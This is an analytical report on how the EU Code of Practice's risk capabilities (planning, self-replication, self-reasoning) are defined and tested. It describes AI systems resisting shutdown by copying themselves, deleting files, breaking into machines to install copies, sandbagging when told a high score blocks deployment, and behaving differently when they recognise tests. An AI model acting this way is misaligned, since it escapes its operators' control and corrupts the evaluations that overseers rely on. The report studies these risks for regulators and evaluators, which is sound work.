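Some of that gap exists because the task times come from people with different expertise. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, but this would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. OpenAI's results are also consistent with Naam's 16 minutes, because a model can succeed on nearly half of three-hour tasks and still succeed on less than 80 per cent of half-hour ones, as Opus 4.5 did.

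These gaps matter to signatories because the Code requires external validity, meaning that a test must be a fair guide to behaviour outside it. A time horizon on METR's suite is good evidence about tidy software tasks. A provider that sells an agent for running training jobs and writing server code would need separate results for each, since a single autonomy score would understate the agent's ability to run training jobs and overstate its ability to write server code.

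### Whether task length measures planning

METR's reason for measuring task length is related to planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. METR's rules for what counts as one task are consistent with this. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up and work in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

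This is close to the description by Shevlane and colleagues, which includes many interdependent steps and adapting to obstacles. It leaves out other parts of that description, such as coping with adversaries and unfamiliar settings.

A model's horizon can grow without any improvement in planning. A model that never looks ahead but gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about half of all 69-step jobs, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If its developer halves the error rate, the model will finish about half of all 138-step jobs, so its horizon, measured as the job length it completes half the time, will double.

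Real results don't follow this simple pattern. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes. If the model made mistakes at a steady rate, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. Tasks of the same length evidently differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR found this with GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Poor planning could partly explain the difference between the tasks it could do and those it couldn't, but so could a missing piece of knowledge.

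Measuring tasks by how long they take people can also exaggerate how much planning a model has to do. METR explains that agents often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and that they need to look up less, so a job that takes a person five hours may take a model a few steps. A high score on such jobs would show that the model is a fluent programmer, but would be weak evidence that it could pursue a goal through months of setbacks.

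A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can finish long tasks and do whatever planning they require, but it doesn't measure how much of the success came from planning. That may often be enough for assessing risk, since a model that can carry out a week-long attack is dangerous whether it succeeds by planning well or by rarely making mistakes. But point (7) of the Code lists planning separately from autonomy, and a provider that uses one time horizon for both entries in effect merges them.

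### Tests aimed at planning itself

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, was designed to test planning on its own. It gives a model a formal puzzle, such as a set of stacked blocks, a list of permitted moves and a target arrangement. The model must write a full sequence of moves, and a program checks whether each move is legal and whether the last one reaches the target. A disguised version replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones without changing the logic. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the standard block puzzles but only about half of the disguised ones, which suggests that it relied partly on familiarity. That model is long out of date, but the comparison would still work with a new one.

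PlanBench measures planning more directly than a time horizon does, because the model can't succeed by knowing a programming library. But it is a poor guide to long-horizon planning in the real world. The model gets every relevant fact in advance, nothing unexpected happens, and a plan with dozens of moves might take a few minutes to carry out. Conventional planning software, which has existed for decades, solves such puzzles very well and poses no systemic risk.

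Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, selling from a vending machine, for about a month. The agent had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for unusual drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money overall. Some months later, newer models did much better in the same offices, helped by a second agent that acted as chief executive. With the same arrangement at the Wall Street Journal, the agents lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

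No single decision in the shop was difficult, but the agent had to pursue one goal for weeks while customers tried to talk it out of its money. That comes closer to what Shevlane and colleagues meant by adapting to adversaries. However, the trial covered only one shop, with no human shopkeeper for comparison, and the different result in another office shows how much depended on the customers. An evaluator could learn a lot from the logs of such a trial, but the result would be hard to turn into a threshold because another provider could not reproduce the same customers.

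Both tests measure planning by performance. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues instead propose a legal definition based on how a system is built. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They would have regulators identify such agents partly by the resources used to build them, because they don't expect safety tests to reveal the danger reliably.

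Bengio later helped to draft the Code, but point (7) covers any model that *can* plan over long periods, whatever its developer designed it to do. The definition in *Science* instead covers systems designed to *prefer* plans whose benefits come later, which is closer to what the Code calls a propensity.

A practical advantage of the design-based definition is that a regulator could apply it by asking for the training records, without having to choose between a 27-minute and a five-hour horizon. The definition works best for a system whose developer rewards it for results months ahead. A language model is a less clear case, since its developer may first train it to predict text and then reward it for finishing coding tasks that take a few hours. Such a model might plan over weeks when a customer asks it to, although nobody designed it to do that. Cohen and colleagues also don't specify how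 many days or months count as "long", so a court would have to decide whether a few hours of rewarded work is long enough.

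## Self-replication: what counts as a copy

A self-replication test can check whether a copy of the model is running at the end of a trial, but researchers disagree about what the model has to copy and how much of the work it must do without help. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves, though under several other published definitions neither had done so.

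### Four meanings of the word

A working copy of a model needs its weights, suitable hardware, a program that answers requests and, if it is to work as an agent, a connection to tools. A model could therefore "copy itself" in at least four senses, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- It starts another instance through an interface. The agent sends a request to the provider's servers, as any customer's software could, and a second agent starts work using the same weights.
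- It copies weights it can already reach and sets up a second working system from them.
- It obtains weights it should not be able to reach, by getting past the security around them.
- It keeps copies running on resources it has obtained, for example by renting computers, and replaces any copies that people shut down.

A model doesn't have to go through these steps in order. If its developer has published the weights, the model could run copies of itself on rented computers without stealing anything.

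Which of these four cases the Code's phrase "capabilities to self-replicate" covers depends on how one reads it. Read literally, it covers any copy a model makes of itself, but read in light of its purpose, it covers only working copies that the operator can't readily control.

| What the model can do | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start another instance through an interface | Arguable, since there is a second agent but only one set of weights | Rarely, since the provider can switch off both |
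| Copy weights it can already reach | Yes | Only if the copy can run where the operator can't readily stop it |
| Obtain weights it should not reach | Only if it also makes a copy | As a step towards replication |
| Keep copies running on resources it has obtained | Yes | Yes |

The two readings differ most over copying weights that are already within reach, which is what the Fudan team tested.

### The Fudan trials

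In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two openly available models with about 70 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands, and told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if a second system with the same functions was running at the end and didn't depend on the first. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither refused the instruction in any trial.

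The Llama agent failed three trials because it lacked basic knowledge of what replication required. For instance, it sometimes started a dummy server in place of the copy's language model. In another failed trial, an agent ended the attempt by shutting down the server running its own model because it had identified a possible technical conflict.

Choosing open models rules out one of the four meanings. If an agent on OpenAI's servers starts a second agent there, Pan and colleagues don't count the second as a separate copy, because both stop when OpenAI switches the servers off.

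In a larger follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the team tested 32 models with ten trials each. This time the agent had to copy itself into a separate container, a closed-off environment that behaves much like a second computer. It had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size, to gain access to the container, transfer its files, and start the model and the agent program. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded.

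Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, according to the study's main results, although its discussion mentions nine. Two of them succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three trials. Models with better scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

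In both studies the researchers gave the agent the most important things it needed to copy itself, including its own weights, its program code and the scripts for starting the model. In the 2025 study it also received a valid login for the target container, which had suitable hardware. The agent had no written procedure, so it had to work out how to use what it was given. The researchers also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it.

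### Whose red line?

Published red lines for self-replication differ. Pan and colleagues quote one from a statement by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, under which AI systems shouldn't be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. In the main trials, humans had explicitly told the agent to copy itself. But the red line seems to be about ability, and a system that can copy itself on request could presumably do so unasked. It's still unclear whether a valid login and a folder of start-up scripts count as help.

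OpenAI's 2023 safety framework set a much stricter test. One of its criteria for "critical" risk was a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. The Fudan agents didn't have to make a profit or survive in the wild. In 2024 Pan and colleagues acknowledged that other threat models require an AI system to earn money and acquire hardware first, and left those threat models to future work.

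*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes the 2025 study as showing replication only when the agent already has access to the target.

Pan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that many threat models treat acquiring resources and self-replicating as separate abilities, so a test of one can take the other as given. They add that people increasingly give agents access to other devices, for example to manage servers, and that an agent may come across a password while reading files.

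This is a good answer on access to computers, since an agent that spends eight hours moving a customer's database will probably have a login for several machines. It is less convincing on access to the weights. A commercial model running on its provider's servers doesn't normally have its own weights in its working folder, and the provider is supposed to keep it that way. The Fudan result therefore applies much more directly to open-weight models than to closed ones.

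The team also criticised earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that models had little ability to replicate. Those tests asked a model to install a different, smaller model, whereas the Fudan agents had to reproduce the system they were running on. The companies had also published too little about their scaffolds for outsiders to tell whether better tools would have changed the result. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the companies were wrong, because the tasks were different. OpenAI's tests included building a server that checks payments on the Bitcoin network, a task a model could fail even if it could copy itself.

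The same trials therefore support opposite answers:

| Definition | Did the Fudan agents self-replicate in the main trials? |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: a running, separate copy with the same functions, on a device the agent can access | Yes |
| The G7 code and Recital 110 of the AI Act: models making copies of themselves | Yes |
| Statement by Bengio, Hinton and others: copying without human approval and assistance | Disputable, since researchers gave the order and the access |
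| OpenAI's 2023 criterion: surviving profitably and replicating in the wild | No |
| Kinniment and colleagues: earning income, buying computing power, setting up copies and adapting | No, since the agents didn't have to earn or buy anything |

A provider and the AI Office could agree that an agent had succeeded in nine trials out of ten and still disagree about whether it has the capability in point (10).

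The AI Act gives some reason to prefer a stricter definition than the Fudan one. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 could already set up a copy from supplied files. If self-replication meant only that, testing for it would reveal little about what makes a frontier model dangerous. Setting up a copy could still matter when combined with a rarer ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers.

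The 2025 study also included a scenario with no explicit order to replicate. The researchers gave one agent a file announcing that its system would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes. The agent copied itself to another device. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign that replication could happen spontaneously, but the evidence is weak because an instruction to keep the system running strongly suggests making a copy, and they report no success rate.

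### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench (Black et al., 2025) is a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. It divides replication into smaller tasks, with 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and persisting there. Tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

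According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto the computers and keep their access.

The published 60 per cent figure is an average over tasks, not a model's chance of replicating. To spread across the internet, an agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). This is only an illustration, since the stages may differ in difficulty and an agent might be able to retry a failed one. The AI Security Institute judged the models unlikely to succeed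 in real-world conditions, partly because its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

The order of difficulty is surprising given the Fudan results. Qwen 2.5 set up a copy of itself in nine trials out of ten in 2024, yet replicating onto new computers was one of the hardest stages for the top models of 2025. The two tests must require quite different things under the same name. The Institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily tell what the difference is.

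The AI Security Institute also defines self-replication differently, as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". This definition covers propensity as well as capability, while RepliBench measures whether a model can do the component tasks. The main Fudan trials wouldn't count under it. The Institute reports no evidence so far of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously.

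*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares the Fudan and RepliBench studies as part of a review of 19 papers. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would generalise beyond the laboratory. They concluded that the two studies' findings conflict and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that replication is unlikely.

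The Fudan and RepliBench results may conflict less than the grade suggests. Uuk and colleagues define autonomous replication as independently creating *and maintaining* copies, and divide it into stealing the weights and adapting to a new environment. The Fudan agents didn't have to steal their weights, and the main trials ended once the copy answered a greeting. An agent could therefore do well in those trials and badly on RepliBench without contradiction.

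The review covers models only up to mid-2025, but one of its warnings also applies to later models. Responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, because that would mean releasing a self-replicating agent onto the open internet. The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, but providers can probably achieve only a limited degree of it for self-replication.

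### Newer tests from 2026

In the Palisade Research paper's main test, an agent has to break into a target computer and leave a working copy of a model there. The Fudan studies did not require a break-in. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on a single data-centre chip, each succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Older models did much worse. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and GPT-5 in none.

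In a further demonstration, a copy broke into another machine and set up a copy of its own. The chain continued across three such steps, each transferring the full weights. Pan and colleagues had also reported a chain in 2024, but it ran on one device, and the first agent had been told to pass the instruction on.

A population of copies can grow if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. With a success rate of one in three, four attempts per copy would be enough, producing 1.3 further copies on average. On real networks, where defenders may notice the first attempt, both the success rate and the number of attempts could be much lower.

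In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, GPT-5.4 presumably copied some other model, because outside testers don't have GPT-5.4's weights. Copying another model takes most of the skill needed for self-replication, but it doesn't meet a strict definition of the term. The paper is therefore best read as evidence about breaking into systems and setting up copies. It gives a closed model's provider little evidence about whether the model could obtain its own weights.

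*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses "self-replication" in another sense, testing whether a model can write a program that reproduces. A program passes only if its copy can also produce a working copy. Five frontier models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters wrote passing programs when given the same prompt. Because the test covers copying of the program rather than the model itself, a provider looking for a model that can escape shutdown would need a different test. The ability to write such a program is still clearly relevant to cyber offence.

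### Why the Code defines exfiltration

The Code's glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" but not self-replication. Exfiltration is complete once the model or an unauthorised actor accesses the weights in secure storage, even if no copy ever runs.

This definition affects what a signatory must report. Under Measure 9.3, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration, to the AI Office within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The first report covers matters such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

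There is no reporting duty for self-replication as such, so similar-looking events can have different results:

- An agent moves its weights out of secure storage to another server and never starts them. This is exfiltration, and the five-day limit applies.
- An agent starts 200 instances of itself overnight through a customer's account. This is arguably self-replication, but no weights have left storage. The company has to report it only if it amounts to a serious breach in some other way or leads to another listed harm, such as serious damage to property.
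- An agent built on an open-weight model breaks into a computer and installs a copy. Published weights are no longer in secure storage, but a cyberattack can also be a serious breach, so the five-day limit may apply anyway.

The definition is also imperfect, which shows that even the Code's defined terms sometimes need to be read in light of their purpose. The word "unauthorised" qualifies the outside actor but not the model. Read literally, the definition means that a company's own agent would commit self-exfiltration if an engineer told it to fetch its weights for a routine installation. The reporting rule avoids this absurd result because it applies only to serious breaches.

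Samwald and colleagues may have defined exfiltration and not self-replication because of the reporting rule. A five-day deadline has to start from an event that a company's security staff can recognise. Self-replication appears in the Code only as a possible source of risk, which a provider considers over weeks or months before release.

Exfiltration was probably also easier to define. Companies already protect their files against theft, and the brackets around "self" let one definition cover theft by a person and by the model itself. The glossary lists self-exfiltration among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Self-replication has no counterpart in ordinary security work. By 2025 researchers had also defined it in several competing ways, so a definition would have required choosing between them.

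The definition of exfiltration applies after something has gone wrong, but most of the Code's assessment takes place beforehand. A provider also can't use the glossary entry in place of a test for point (10), because a model that can't reach its own weights may still be very good at setting up copies.

### Three abilities in one entry

Point (10) also covers the abilities to "self-improve" and to "modify its own implementation environment". Each ability needs a separate test, because a model can succeed at one and fail at the others.

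A replication test checks whether the copy matches the original in every important respect. The Fudan definition requires the same functionality, and OpenAI once refused to count attempts in which its o1 model had installed an easier model than the one the task specified. A self-improvement test instead measures whether a system performs better after the model has worked on it. A model that trained a stronger successor would have improved on itself without making a copy under the Fudan definition.

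Modifying the implementation environment is a separate ability. The agent that shut down its own model's server in the 2024 trials failed to replicate, but it did change its environment. In the 2025 study, Pan and colleagues gave an agent a target device with too little free storage, and it deleted existing files to make room. An evaluator testing for this ability would track which software, permissions and safeguards an agent changes, including in trials where it completes its task.

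A single score for point (10) would therefore be hard to interpret. If a provider reported 40 per cent, the AI Office wouldn't know whether the model copied itself, trained a better version or rewrote its monitoring software in those trials. Separate results for each behaviour would be more useful. For replication, the provider should also state who supplied the weights, the computer and the instruction to copy.

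## Self-reasoning: what counts, and the problem of models that recognise tests

On a literal reading, self-reasoning is the easiest of the four capabilities for a current model to show, and the most likely to make tests of the other three unreliable. Point (8) of the Code gives two examples: a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, and its ability to know if it is being evaluated. A chatbot that can name the company that built it has arguably met the first. A model that knows it is being evaluated may behave differently, so its test scores for planning or self-replication could poorly predict what it does for customers.

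### What the examples cover

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists facts that the best models can already give about themselves: that they are AI systems, who developed them, when their training knowledge ends, and that they have no lasting memory. This takes very little reasoning, since a developer can train a model to give the right answers. If point (8) covered such answers, nearly every chatbot would have the capability, and the Act's restriction to the frontier would have no effect here.

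Researchers have built harder tests of self-knowledge. Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes it as a benchmark of several kinds of self-knowledge, with one subset on recognising evaluations. *AwarenessBench* (2026) divides self-awareness alone into four functions:

- whether the model knows what it does and doesn't know, judged by comparing its own estimate of its ability with its accuracy;
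- whether it recognises that some claims about itself are impossible;
- whether it can pick out its own earlier output without a reminder;
- whether its description of itself stays the same when researchers ask repeatedly.

A model could easily do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might describe itself consistently but fail to predict which questions it will get wrong.

The Code's term "self-reasoning" probably comes from research on agents rather than research on self-knowledge. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) quotes a definition published earlier that year by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which describes self-reasoning as an agent's ability to "deduce and apply information about itself in service of an objective". Under this definition, a model has to use what it knows about itself to pursue a goal.

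Phuong and colleagues mostly tested self-modification, in which an agent changes its own settings. The Code's second draft similarly emphasises modifying the environment, so their work is the most likely source of the label.

### Whether debugging counts

A coding agent that installs a missing software library reasons about its environment and modifies it, so it meets the literal wording of point (8) while doing routine work.

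Fronsdal and Lindner also define self-reasoning broadly. In their tests, an agent receives an explicit task, such as a series of arithmetic problems, and can run commands in a closed-off computing environment. To do well, it has to discover something the instructions may not mention. In one test, a configuration file limits how many messages the agent can send, and it can't finish unless it raises the limit. In another, the agent has to notice and fix a bug in its calculator program that produces obviously wrong answers. Fronsdal and Lindner count both as self-reasoning because they include the agent's tools and the program around it in its "self".

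The calculator test looks like plain debugging, since a programmer who repairs a broken calculator learns nothing about herself. The message limit is different because the agent must realise that the limit applies to it. A sensible boundary for point (8) would therefore be whether the agent needs a fact about itself to solve the problem. Moving a customer's database wouldn't count, however much debugging it took, unless the agent had to do something like notice that its own memory would run out halfway through and plan around that.

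Two control versions of the self-modification tests help an evaluator apply this boundary. In one, the agent solves the same puzzles in an environment where it has nothing to change. In the other, the instructions specify exactly which setting to change. If an agent passes both but fails the full test, it can evidently solve the puzzles and make the change, but does not realise that a change is needed.

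The agents had ten attempts at each task. Only the most capable models of 2024 showed much of the ability. Their scores fell markedly with fewer hints, and none passed the hardest versions. These results are dated, but one is still relevant to providers. Carefully written background instructions improved performance by 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the task, so a low score may partly reflect how the evaluator introduced the test.

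### Google's later tests

Phuong and colleagues published a second group of tests in 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for eleven of them that measure situational awareness. Here, that means a model's ability to reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting and act on that reasoning to reach a goal. In one test, "Max Tokens", the agent's settings limit it to outputs too short for the task, so it has to notice the restriction and edit its own configuration.

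Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges. It also solved one of four challenges on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Google used 50 attempts and ran the tests on an earlier version of the model that it considered similar. The results are almost a year old, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

Google's staff also read transcripts of the attempts and found several in which the model showed clear awareness of being in an artificial environment. In an easier version of "Max Tokens", it wrote that the instructions were "likely a test" of its ability to change its own constraints. The model could therefore recognise a test even though it failed most of the challenges that required it to use facts about its situation.

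This is good evidence that point (8) combines separate capabilities, although a few transcripts don't establish how often the model recognised tests. In practice, these capabilities seem to be stating facts about the model itself, using facts about its implementation and environment, and recognising tests. Implementation and environment are hard to separate because, for example, a configuration file that restricts an agent belongs to both.

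### Three ways to measure test recognition

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises evaluations is to ask it. In a 2025 study described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance.

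A second method looks at a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, on this activity in six models. In every model, the probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This means that, given one random prompt of each kind, the probe would rate the evaluation prompt as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this doesn't establish that the models use it.

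The probe might also be picking up superficial differences, such as a multiple-choice layout. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines this possibility in models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. In the smaller ones, the signal was concentrated in a few words or phrases, which suggests pattern-matching. Models near 12 billion parameters reasoned much more about the evaluation itself, though they also showed more signs of having memorised benchmarks. An evaluator can hide a multiple-choice layout fairly easily, but rewording the questions may not help if a larger model recognises a test from what it is about.

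The third method is to read the model's written reasoning and count the remarks about tests. The count depends on which remarks the evaluator includes. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a graded scale that runs from hedged remarks ("this might be a test") to confident recognition. Comments about being in a "sandbox" also count as awareness. This could inflate the figure for a coding agent, which may only be describing where it normally works, since signatories to the Code are expected to run models in sandboxes.

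The count can also be too low. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the right answers. The hints often changed a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. A model might likewise react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one training run. A provider that measured it only at the start of such a run would have reported about a tenth of the final figure.

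Comparisons between companies are less reliable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reports on whether models recognise tests, including those by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, use different metrics. Some measure what a model represents internally, and others measure what it says or does. If one company reports 5 per cent and another 20, the second company's model isn't necessarily better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark designed for frontier models, could eventually provide a common scale.

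### Why recognition casts doubt on other results

A model can deliberately do worse on a test than it is able to, but it can't easily do better without cheating. Test recognition therefore casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones. This is a problem for the Code, because providers need low scores to argue that a model hasn't reached a risk tier. Low benchmark scores also help a provider claim the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, so a model that deliberately underperformed would make the exemption easier to obtain.

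There is some evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests, but much less that they do so unprompted. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then warned it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another study, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a result may show only that models follow instructions.

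Google looked for deliberate underperformance in Gemini 3 Pro and found none. It ran automated checks in every risk area, and staff also read transcripts from the tests of AI research and misalignment.

Recognising a test can also lower a model's score without the model trying to mislead anyone. Another of Google's challenges gives the agent a faulty calculator. Gemini 3 Pro considered whether to fix it, and reasoned that in "these environments" one usually sticks with the tool provided, because the expected answers might be based on its odd results. An agent that acted on this reasoning would fail the challenge because it had recognised that the situation was artificial.

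Tests of how a model tends to behave usually err in the other direction, making it look too safe. In the simulated scenarios of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 per cent of the time, and up to 8 per cent with an auditor set up for red-teaming (actively looking for failures). When the models recognised a scenario as an evaluation, they typically acted more safely, but recognising it sometimes led them to misbehave.

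Suppose a model misbehaves in 2.5 per cent of an evaluation's scenarios, recognises half of the scenarios as tests, and never misbehaves in those. Its rate in the other half is then 5 per cent. If it instead recognises nine scenarios in ten, its rate in the remaining tenth is 25 per cent. The same 2.5 per cent result could therefore come from a fairly reliable model or a very unreliable one, depending on a recognition rate that researchers can't yet measure well.

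The problem also affects safety arguments that rely on a model's ignorance of its situation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation of its models, concludes that they pose a low risk of severe harm because their situational awareness is limited. That is reasonable as long as the tests of situational awareness are accurate, but a model with enough awareness might recognise those tests too.

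This seems unlikely for Gemini 3 Pro, since the model would have had to hold back across many attempts without revealing it in its reasoning. Google found that 99.98 per cent of the model's reasoning transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85 per cent were informative about its output. But a readable transcript can still leave something out, so this evidence will become less reassuring as models become more capable.

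### How the Code deals with recognition

Samwald and colleagues deal with this problem mainly through the rules on deception. The glossary's definition of deception includes recognising a test and then underperforming, so a provider that finds its model can recognise tests has good reason to check whether the model also underperforms on them.

Appendix 3.2, which requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, gives "sandbagging", the usual name for deliberate underperformance, as an example. This covers the most obvious danger, but a model could react to a test in other ways:

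| What the model does when it recognises a test | Is it deception under the glossary? | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as it would anyway | No | Appendix 1.3.1(8), which lists the ability as a potential source of risk |
| Does worse on purpose | Yes, if this evades or undermines oversight | Appendix 3.2, on deception |
| Behaves more safely than it would with customers | Probably, if evaluators regularly reach false conclusions as a result | Appendix 3.2, which also requires evaluators to bring out a model's propensities |
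| Fails because it misreads what the evaluator wants | Doubtful, unless it happens systematically | Appendix 3.1, on internal validity |

Unusually safe behaviour can count because the definition begins with behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", which doesn't require an intention to mislead. The definition later mentions goals that involve evading oversight, but those words follow "including", so they are an example, not a requirement, though a provider could argue otherwise.

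The techniques Appendix 3.2 suggests are less helpful. They include more computing time, better tools, improved instructions and further training. Apart from the training, these mostly help a model that is already trying to do well. The measures the Future of Life Institute found in reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were largely of this kind. It found no measures in the reports of five other developers.

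The glossary's entry on internal validity has better suggestions. An evaluator can repeat a test under different conditions, inspect the model's attempts in detail, and use techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight. Appendix 3.4 also gives evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to its internal activity, which they need to train a probe.

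Monitoring after release provides a further check that doesn't rely on an artificial test. If a model that followed every rule in testing starts breaking rules when customers use it, the provider has reason to doubt the test results. But this evidence is available only once the model is in use.

Signatories have to *minimise* the risk of deception but don't have to rule it out, so a provider can meet this duty and still be unsure whether its model held back. Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin should account for that uncertainty. The more often a model recognises tests, the further its score should be from the next risk tier before its provider treats the risk as acceptable.

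### Whether "know" is the wrong word

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers too readily describe models in mental terms. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. This impressed her trainers, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce a fitting combination by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

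Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and the use of verbs such as "know" and "pretend". One study they criticise is "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated", by Needham and colleagues. The models in that study sorted transcripts, which doesn't show that they knew anything about their own situation. An image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues recommend the principle of parsimony, which means not explaining behaviour by a complex mental process if a simpler explanation will do.

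Their paper doesn't discuss the Code, but point (8) uses the verb they object to, "know", in "its ability to know if it is being evaluated". Their objection is a strong argument against treating transcript-sorting as proof of this ability. It also applies to the probes, since the image classifier's internal states presumably differ between indoor and outdoor scenes too.

The objection is weaker against tests of what an agent does. An agent that finds and raises its own message limit has used a fact about its own situation, whether or not it has anything like a mind. The control versions that Fronsdal and Lindner built also help rule out simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation awareness partly in terms of behaviour, as acting differently when under evaluation.

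Point (8) can therefore be read as describing behaviour under test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already takes this approach. It defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", without settling whether a model can know anything. In November 2025, Google's tests of this ability had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Since April 2026, the definition has been part of a capability level that also covers stealth. Once a model reaches that level, Google commits to periodically assessing the remaining misalignment risk.

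Regulators have dealt with products that recognise tests before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators could rely on the difference between emissions in the laboratory and on the road, without deciding whether the software *knew* about the test. Engineers had designed that software to cheat, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

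Under this reading, a model "knows" it is being evaluated if the presence of a test reliably changes its behaviour when everything else stays the same. An evaluator could give it the same task many times, with and without signs of a test, and compare the results. This would supply the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues find missing in much of the research. The Code's definition of deception is already similar, because the false beliefs it mentions are those of the people misled.

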